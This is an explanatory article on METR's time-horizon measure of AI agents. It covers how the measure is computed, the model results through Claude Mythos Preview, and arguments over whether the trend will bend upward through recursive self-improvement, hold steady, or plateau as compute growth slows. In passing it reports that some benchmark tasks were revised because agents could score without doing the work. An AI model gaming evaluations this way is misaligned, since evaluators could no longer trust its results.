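# Would AI That Can Work for Months Show Up as a Break in Benchmark Trends, and What Would a Plateau Mean?

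## How the length of a task became a measure of AI ability

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read and edit files, check the results and try again, for as many steps as a job needs. The best-known measure of agents' ability is the length of the jobs they can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need for the same job. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' models from outside, published this measure in March 2025 and called it the time horizon. By then, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years.

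According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart of that growth for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. If the task length on the chart keeps doubling, it will reach a month of human work before long, and then a year. People disagree about whether it can get there just by continuing as before, and about what a plateau would mean. Much of the disagreement stems from different views of what the chart measures.

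### Why time and not test scores

Researchers used to track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of test problems. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that models soon solve nearly everything on a given benchmark (this is called saturation), someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. No single test was easy enough to measure GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and also hard enough to challenge a 2025 model, which can write working programs.

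The time a task takes a person gives a common scale across benchmarks, since a task that takes an hour is presumably harder than one that takes a minute. METR also used this measure because, according to its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed able to do each step but unable to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks are a good way to find the limits of what agents can do.

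Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in the accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They credit the basic idea to Richard Ngo, who suggested in 2023 describing an AI system by the amount of working time over which it still beats most human experts. The paper added a way to measure something like this.

### The method, step by step

The researchers began with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97, mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. The other 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds. The team wrote these because the oldest language models fail at nearly everything that takes a minute, and without shorter tasks it could not have put GPT-2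 and GPT-3 on the chart.

The shortest task is to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator thirtyfold with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the premise of the chart but admires the care that went into the tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he picks out one of the longest, which is to write software that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. The dataset lists it at 23 hours 37 minutes.

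The parts of a task, in this sense, have to depend on each other. METR explains on its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since you could divide them among a thousand people. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense if you remember what you already tried.

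METR paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks in the same computing environment as the agents, and offered bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. Its own staff did the tasks that take a few seconds. The team used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together), which limits how much one very slow person can raise the figure. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no successful run. RE-Bench tasks instead have a fixed time of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about that time.

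The researchers then ran each model as an agent in a fairly simple scaffold, the software that sends a model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Each agent tried every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, an agent must reach the level set for the human testers to pass.

If you now plot an agent's success rate against human time, on a logarithmic scale (so that the step from one minute to two is as wide as the step from one hour to two), success falls as the tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues summarise the fall with a logistic curve, which one can write as

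p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task with human time t. The researchers fit h and b to the results separately for each model. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any b, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^b, so each doubling of the task's length divides those odds by 2^b.

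In item response theory, psychologists fit a similar curve to exam results, but they usually infer a question's difficulty from the examinees' answers. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which is why h is in minutes and hours rather than an abstract unit of ability. Tasks come in families, such as crosswords of different sizes, so each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√n to keep a big family from dominating the result.

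The last step is to plot each model's h, again on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. The points fell close to a straight line, which on such a scale means exponential growth. h doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The researchers trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it, because if their tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper.

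### The curve with real numbers in it

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart on May 8, 2026. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon, the human time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, was 3 hours 6 minutes. Taking h as 16 hours, we can estimate b from these two figures. At the 80% point, p is 0.8, so (t/h)^b equals 1/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. The ratio t/h is 3.1/16, or about 0.194, so b is ln 0.25 divided by ln 0.194, or about 0.85.

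With h and b in hand, the formula gives a prediction for a task of any length:

| Human time of the task | Predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 12% |

The last two rows are extrapolations and too uncertain to rely on, but they show how gently the curve falls. If the curve held that far, an agent with a horizon of two working days would complete about one in eight month-long tasks. The gentle slope also means that the agent would be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. For a 99% chance of success, the task would have to shrink to about four minutes. That figure is also extrapolated from the curve. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

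Because 16 hours is a lower bound on the 50% horizon, 0.85 is an upper bound on b. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, b would be 0.68. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which gives a similar b, between 0.77 and 1. Over the years the paper covers, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so choosing 50% greatly affects the horizon reported for a given model but has little effect on the trend.

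### From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview

The table lists some of the leading models since 2023. The first five rows are from the table METR published in January 2026. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
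| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

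That is about eight doublings in a little over three years. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, after publishing the January table. The widening intervals matter more. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, you need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, including tasks the agent fails, and there are few very long ones. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

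METR had anticipated this problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR replaced that set, now known as TH1.0, with a larger one, TH1.1. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53, often because the description was confusing or because an agent could get the points without doing the work. The number of tasks that take eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty at the upper end. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1.0 to 2.3 times under TH1.1.

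Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend line since 2023 became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the set, so an apparent break in the trend may partly reflect the choice of tasks. A further set, TH2, belongs to the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

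### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

A time horizon of 16 hours refers to the time a person would need for a task. Many people misread it as the time the agent can work on its own. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent may also run unattended for a week without making progress, and that would not raise its horizon.

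An agent with a 16-hour horizon can do only some of the work a person does in 16 hours. It fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the failures are spread unevenly across tasks. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its estimate of the model's horizon at the time. The agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. The 50% success rate therefore depends partly on chance and partly on which tasks are in the set, and nearly all of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

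A task's length also depends on who is timed. The human testers start each task without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real repair jobs from METR's own code to both the people who maintain that code and outside contractors. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. These were only a handful of jobs in one organisation, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. If it roughly does, a 16-hour task on METR's scale could take someone who already knows the project a morning.

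When METR's researchers ran the human testers' attempts through the same calculation, they got a horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR had paid the testers to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is too low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to the next task. Still, a worker, whether human or AI, can fail at tasks shorter than its horizon.

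### Jumps, bends and plateaus

People who expect a "sharp break" in the trend may have quite different things in mind, and it helps to write the trend down. As long as growth is exponential,

log₂ h = a + T/D

where T is calendar time, D is the doubling time and a sets the level of the line. A *jump* is a sudden rise in a, after which the old D may resume: the line steps up and then continues parallel to its former course. A *bend* is a lasting change in D, upward if doublings start to come faster and downward if they start to come more slowly. A *plateau* is a stretch in which the horizon grows far more slowly than before, or not at all, so that D becomes very long.

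"Sharp break" can also mean growth without limit. Suppose that D keeps shrinking, with each doubling taking a tenth less time than the one before. Growth would then be faster than exponential, and infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first. The line on the chart would curve upward and approach vertical at a definite date. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI would have an infinite 50% horizon if it had at least a 50% chance of success on every task human experts can do, however long.

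A forecast can change much more if the trend bends (the doubling time changes) than if it jumps (the horizon shifts once). Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. One working month, about 167 hours, is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at their assumed doubling time of 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later.

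A jump and a bend in the trend can look alike for a long time. If a trend doubles every seven months, a fourfold jump puts it two doublings ahead at once. A bend to a doubling time of four months takes about 19 months to get that far ahead, and only then passes the jump. With a handful of models a year and error bars as wide as those in the table, a few high points may fit either explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He grants that, looking only at public models, one could argue for a jump, with a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. But he thinks this explanation fails once the models that Anthropic has kept internal are included, and that the rate itself has changed.

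Plateaus pose a different problem. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so a plateau can't be foreseen from the earlier trend. Kwa and colleagues conclude that, without some sign of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when a plateau will come or how long it will last.

Agents could still reach a month of work without a break in the trend. Going from 16 hours to 167, about a month of work, takes about 3.4 doublings. At the 2025 paper's doubling time of 207 days, that would take a little under two years (METR's more recent fits give shorter doubling times). A working year of 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, or about four years. People dispute whether ability can really grow that way, by more of the same. Would agents that can do months of human work show up as a jump or an upward bend in the time-horizon trend, arrive while the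 trend continues at its old pace, or not show up in it at all? If the trend plateaus instead, how far should that push back forecasts of advanced AI, and how much reassurance would it give about dangerous AI?

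## The view that the trend must bend upward

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect the line on METR's chart to curve upward. Both forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances very rapidly. When METR published the chart, Kokotajlo suggested that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the one before. He and Lifland worked out that this would bring human-level AI in 2028.

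The view that the trend must bend upward rests on three arguments. One is based on the definition of human-level AI, another on the skills that long projects need, and the third on AI speeding up AI research. You can accept any of them without the others, and they imply different curves.

### A system with no longest task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as this argument uses the term, is an AI that can do every task human experts can do. The argument has four steps:

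1. An AGI has at least a 50% chance of success on every task that experts can do, however long the task is.
2. There is then no task length beyond which its success rate falls below 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite.
3. A horizon that grows exponentially is a definite number of hours on every date, however distant.
4. So if anyone ever builds an AGI, the horizon must have outgrown the exponential by then.

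Kwa and colleagues make this argument in an appendix to METR's paper, and expect the line to approach vertical at the date AGI is deployed. They also point out that an infinite horizon doesn't mean unlimited ability. An AI that succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, but people still wouldn't trust it with anything important.

Kokotajlo gives the example of an AI that reliably completes projects that take a professional ten years. It would need four more doublings to reach projects of 160 years, which would take two years if each doubling took six months. Kokotajlo can't see what the AI would still have to learn in that time, so he thinks that at some point it would become able to do tasks of any length without going through further doublings.

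The argument is valid, but its last step is conditional on the current path leading to AGI. Someone who is confident that the trend is exponential can conclude instead that the current path doesn't lead there. And even if you do expect AGI, the argument gives you no reason to expect it sooner. Suppose you had thought that a horizon of one working year would be enough for AGI, and had read its date off the exponential. If you then learn that AGI needs an infinite horizon, it requires more than you thought. The trend has to speed up at some point to get there, but you have no new reason to think it will do so before your original date.

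The infinity may also come from the unit of measurement. Suppose we had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat them. That number would have risen for decades and then gone to infinity once no amount of thinking was enough, even if the programs kept improving at about the same rate as before. Human time is a good unit only while an AI is worse than people, so a vertical line on METR's chart could mean only that AI had overtaken them, not that it was improving faster.

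Step 2 has its own problem, because it assumes that very long tasks have a well-defined length. METR estimates how long a task takes people from successful attempts only. This makes little difference for a one-hour task. But Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which other mathematicians had been trying to prove for centuries. Calling it a seven-year task describes only the attempt that worked. It would be odd to say that an AI that failed at a similar problem "can't do what people do in seven years", since most people can't do it in any number of years. An AI that solved half of all such problems would have a horizon of roughly ten years on METR's measure, and it might already be better than any human expert.

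The argument depends on how the horizon is defined. If the AI is compared with people's own success rate at each task length, the horizon becomes infinite once the AI is ahead at every length. If the success rate is fixed at 50%, as METR does, the horizon could stay finite even for an AI that outperforms everyone. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the comparison with people, fitting one success curve to METR's human testers and one to each model, and taking the task length at which the two cross. That length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and the trend points to human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. The human curve is a weak basis for this forecast, though, because METR's payment scheme rewarded testers for giving up early. People with more reason to persist would have set a higher success rate for the models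 to match.

### Fewer new skills for each doubling

The argument from skills is more useful for forecasting, because it gives a reason for the trend to speed up well before AGI. Its premise is that people don't seem to have horizons in the way agents do. As the AI Futures Project puts it, a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. People usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, whereas an agent working beyond its horizon soon stops making progress.

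The Project argues that people handle a long job as a series of short ones. Mark Zuckerberg spent twenty years building Facebook, and at each stage he was doing something fairly ordinary, such as programming the site, raising money or hiring. He also had to be able to learn new skills, combine them and decide which to use when. An agent with these general abilities could use them on projects of any length. The Project therefore expects an AI to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although task length grows by a similar factor in both cases.

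In Kokotajlo's simple model, each human skill starts to matter at a certain task length. Many already matter in hour-long tasks, some start to matter only in week-long tasks, and hardly any matter in ten-year tasks but not in one-year tasks. If AIs acquire skills at a constant pace, and each doubling of task length requires 10% fewer new skills than the last, then each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

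Both suppositions are open to doubt. The constant pace fits badly with the Project's own account of why agents have trouble with long tasks. AI companies can have a model practise a short task a billion times, but a billion run-throughs of a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours of play. The skills that matter only in long projects are therefore the hardest to practise, and even if there are few of them, each may take much longer to learn. Skills also come in degrees, so the list of missing skills will never run out if agents get better at planning bit by bit and longer projects keep requiring better planning.

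The argument also depends on what makes a long task hard. Speeding up METR's trading simulator, an eight-hour task, requires more insight and far more steps than picking out a shell script, a three-second task. If agents fail at the longer task because they lack the insight, then an agent that acquires it can go on to longer tasks that need nothing deeper. But if they fail because every step carries a small chance ε of a mistake they can't undo, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to one half at about n = 0.69/ε. Each doubling of the horizon then requires halving the error rate, and only an error rate of zero would make the horizon infinite. People make mistakes too and still finish long projects, so a lot depends on how well agents can notice and repair their errors.

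The measurements so far don't show doublings getting easier. METR's method treats each doubling of human time as the same step up in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. That is the opposite of what you'd expect if each doubling were already adding less difficulty than the last. This result doesn't refute Kokotajlo's model, which is mostly about tasks that take weeks or years. METR has almost no data on tasks that long, so the case that later doublings will be easier has to rest on theory.

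### How quickly shrinking doublings add up

Suppose the first doubling takes four months, which is close to recent estimates, and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings then last 4 months, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and so on. The first n of them take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit within 40 months. The table compares this with a steady doubling time of four months. Both projections start from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in May 2026. That figure is only a lower bound, so the dates are illustrative.

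| Horizon | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A working month (167 hours) | 13.5 months (June 2027) | 12 months (May 2027) |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 27.9 months (September 2028) | 20.8 months (early 2028) |
| Forty working years (80,000 hours) | 49.2 months (June 2030) | 29 months (October 2028) |
| Infinite | never | 40 months (September 2029) |

The two columns give nearly the same date for a working month. Their dates for a working year are seven months apart, and in the last row one column gives 2029 and the other never. The rate at which doubling times shrink also affects later milestones much more than earlier ones. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months, and if each takes 20% less, after 20 months. The horizon reaches a working month after 12.7 months in the first case and 10.6 in the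 second. So the dispute about the shape of the curve matters a lot for the date of AGI but little for when agents can do a month of work.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The third argument is that each doubling will take less calendar time if AI does more of the research, even if long tasks don't get easier and every doubling needs as much research as the one before. Kwa and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research and development once horizons reached tens of hours, and that this would shorten the time from then until one-month horizons. Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, is around the start of that range.

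AI that can do AI research would cause runaway progress only if the feedback loop is strong enough, though people often assume it must. More capable models make researchers more productive, the researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make the next models more capable. If each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, the effect dies down.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out which case we are in. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI is enough to keep speeding up its own progress while the outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

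- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (Algorithms are twice as efficient if a model of the same ability needs half the training compute.) Both have been roughly tripling every year, so the return is about 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
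- The response of research effort to capability is how much each extra ECI point adds to effective research effort. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this one.

The product exceeds 1 if the unknown quantity is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point makes AI research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for Anthropic the test is whether switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

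To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The strength of the whole loop is then roughly 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs.

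A loop of that strength still matters. Each gain in research leads to another a bit more than half its size, which leads to another in the same proportion, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56) times the original gain, so in the long run a gain ends up about 2.3 times as large as it would have been without the loop. The trend could therefore bend upward and then continue at the new, faster pace, but it would not keep accelerating.

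The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers put their gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would lower the figure to about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also leaves out another, slower feedback loop, in which better models earn more revenue, which buys more chips.

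Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces that process's computation to almost nothing, the total falls by half, and further progress then depends on the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. On METR's chart, such a spurt would look like the start of the curve Kokotajlo expects, but the old rate would then return.

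### What the curve fits can and can't rule out

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last, the horizon follows a type of hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. With the numbers in the table above, the horizon after T months is 16/(1 − T/40)^6.6 hours. Kwa and colleagues tried a hyperbola on the data up to early 2025 and found that it fit poorly, whereas an exponential fit very well (R² of at least 0.96, where 1 would be perfect). But in a plain hyperbola, which has an exponent of 1 where this formula has 6.6, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If that is the one they tried, it bends upward much more sharply than Kokotajlo's curve, and its poor fit is little evidence against milder curves. Kwa and colleagues also considered more flexible curves but decided against them, because with only 12 frontier models they would probably have been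 fitting noise.

Later data haven't settled the question. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis of METR's TH1.1 results with GPT-5.2 as its latest addition, compares an exponential, two curves that can grow faster, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ, and again the differences are larger for the distant milestones. The exponential reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032, while one of the faster curves reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but the data had no noticeable effect on that date, which was determined by the analyst's starting assumptions.

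One steep version of the forecast has already missed. In 2025 a forum user, tdko, pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. METR had just measured GPT-5's at 25 minutes. In May 2026, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was still only 3 hours 6 minutes. This counts against the particular curve the AI Futures Project drew, but the Project also gave some weight to an ordinary exponential, and a gentler upward bend would have fit these measurements and gone unnoticed.

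In a note for METR on the limits of time horizons (2026), a main author of METR's paper calls the infinite-horizon argument good and expects growth to become faster than exponential eventually. He adds that there is little data on how strong the effect will be. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the setting for this effect can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

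### A bend could be gradual

If the trend must bend upward, it could do so in different ways. The argument from definition fixes only the end point, so the horizon could double steadily through months, years and decades of human work and then shoot up at the last moment. The skills argument suggests a smoother curve, unless one ability, such as long-term planning, is holding everything else back. In that case, learning it could produce a sudden jump. Feedback from AI research would build up as AI took over more of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models already show the faster rate.

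None of these arguments requires a sharp break before agents can do a month of work. In the example with 10% shorter doublings, the horizon reaches 167 hours after twelve months, compared with 128 hours on a steady trend. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of METR's confidence interval was more than twice the estimate, so a 30% difference would be well within the measurement uncertainty. Kokotajlo could therefore be right about the curve, and the chart could still look like a straight line when agents start doing a month's work.

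## The view that the trend follows its inputs: steady while they grow, flatter when they slow

Another possible explanation for the straight line on METR's chart is that it follows the growth of AI companies' inputs. Since 2019, these companies have used exponentially more computing power (compute), and they have also hired more researchers and gathered more training data. Agents' horizons grew exponentially over the same years. If input growth caused this, agents will reach a month of work after three or four more doublings, with no break in the trend, as long as inputs keep growing at the same pace. The line will flatten if input growth slows.

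### Many small gains make a smooth line

A press account of METR's original paper, Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), attributes the growth to better reasoning, tool use, error recovery and execution of instructions. Each of these can improve gradually, and the improvements multiply. In the simple error model from the previous section, halving the rate of fatal mistakes doubles the horizon. An agent that makes 30% fewer mistakes and learns to repair 30% of the ones that used to be fatal cuts that rate to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of what it was, so these two modest gains roughly double its horizon.

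A sudden advance in one skill would also show up only faintly in METR's curve. The curve averages over a couple of hundred tasks, and the advance would help an agent pass only those where that skill was the one thing missing.

Agents did get a new ingredient on the way from minutes to hours, although people who hold this view sometimes say otherwise. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose only from about five minutes for GPT-4 to nine for GPT-4o, fourteen months later. Growth seemed to be faltering when o1 arrived with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Lee describes o1 as OpenAI's first "reasoning model", a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On the chart, the change looks like a somewhat steeper stretch of line. Agents that can work for a month may need another new ingredient and still arrive without a visible break in the trend.

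### Extending the line to a month of work

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that their trend would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031, Infobae reported.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, repeated the exercise with data up to April 2026. Their paper is about whether companies will stop buying software and have agents build it, so they wanted to know when agents could do a working day, week, month or year of programming. They fitted one line to the leading models since 2023, whose horizons doubled about every 129 days (95% interval: 102 to 154), and another to all the leading models since 2019. They left out models with horizons above 16 hours, which METR considers unreliable. Leading models had already passed the working day at 50% by February 2026. The later milestones fall as follows:

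| Milestone | Line fitted since 2023 | Line fitted since 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working week (40 hours), 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours), 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

The faster line puts the 50% working month between April 2027 and February 2028. That range covers only the uncertainty from which models were in the sample, not from METR's choice of tasks, so the true range is wider.

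Malo and colleagues also tested how well this kind of extrapolation had worked before. They fitted a line to the frontier models released before February 2025, when coding agents arrived, and compared it with the eight that METR measured afterwards. All eight were above the line, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the predicted one, or nearly two doublings. This is evidence against the view that the pace is fixed, but it is less of a problem for the view that horizons follow inputs, if some input also started growing faster.

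### How compute could set the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the view into a model. They start with the assumption that a horizon depends on two things:

h = F(A × C)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F can be any smooth function.

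Better algorithms have to come from somewhere. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find them by running experiments, and that the supply of compute for experiments, E, is what limits them:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ determines how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β determines how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles when the two effects balance, with A^β rising as fast as E^λ. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. With compute growing as fast as it has been, settling takes only months, so the model leaves out the transition.

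The last assumption is that companies keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate, g, while A grows at (λ/β) × g. Adding the growth of C and A gives

growth rate of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. In principle, γ could change as models get bigger. But horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, and in this model that can only happen if γ was constant too. If it stays constant, everything in front of g is a fixed number, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

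Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and they cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts λ/β at about 0.95. The fixed number is then about 0.89. If compute quadruples every year, horizons grow 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every 207 days. This matches METR's original trend almost exactly, though with estimates this rough the match is partly luck. If the growth rate halves, so that compute only doubles every year, horizons take about thirteen and a half months to double.

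### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

Testing whether γ is constant requires models that share the same algorithms and differ only in compute. Whitfill and colleagues used two openly available model families that come close to this, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from their scores on other benchmarks. If γ is constant, horizon plotted against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

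A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell a little below the line. This may be because all the Llama models were trained on the same text, which left the big ones with less data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, since it comes from two model families and some of the flattening remained after the correction.

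If that flattening is real, each extra unit of compute yields less as models grow, and a slowdown delays progress more. In their main forecast, a slowdown delays one-week horizons by two years. When they let γ fall in line with the data, the delay is seven years.

### From OpenAI's spending plans to 2033

The forecast uses OpenAI's compute because OpenAI has the longest record of both spending and horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the company's past spending partly from its tax filings, and took its future spending up to 2030 from a news report of its own projections. Under those projections, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028, then more slowly. After 2030, the researchers assume it keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate.

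With these inputs, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% success the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is always a little over two doublings behind the 50% horizon, so the slowdown affects more doublings. If each doubling takes fourteen months instead of seven, every remaining doubling adds seven months to the delay.

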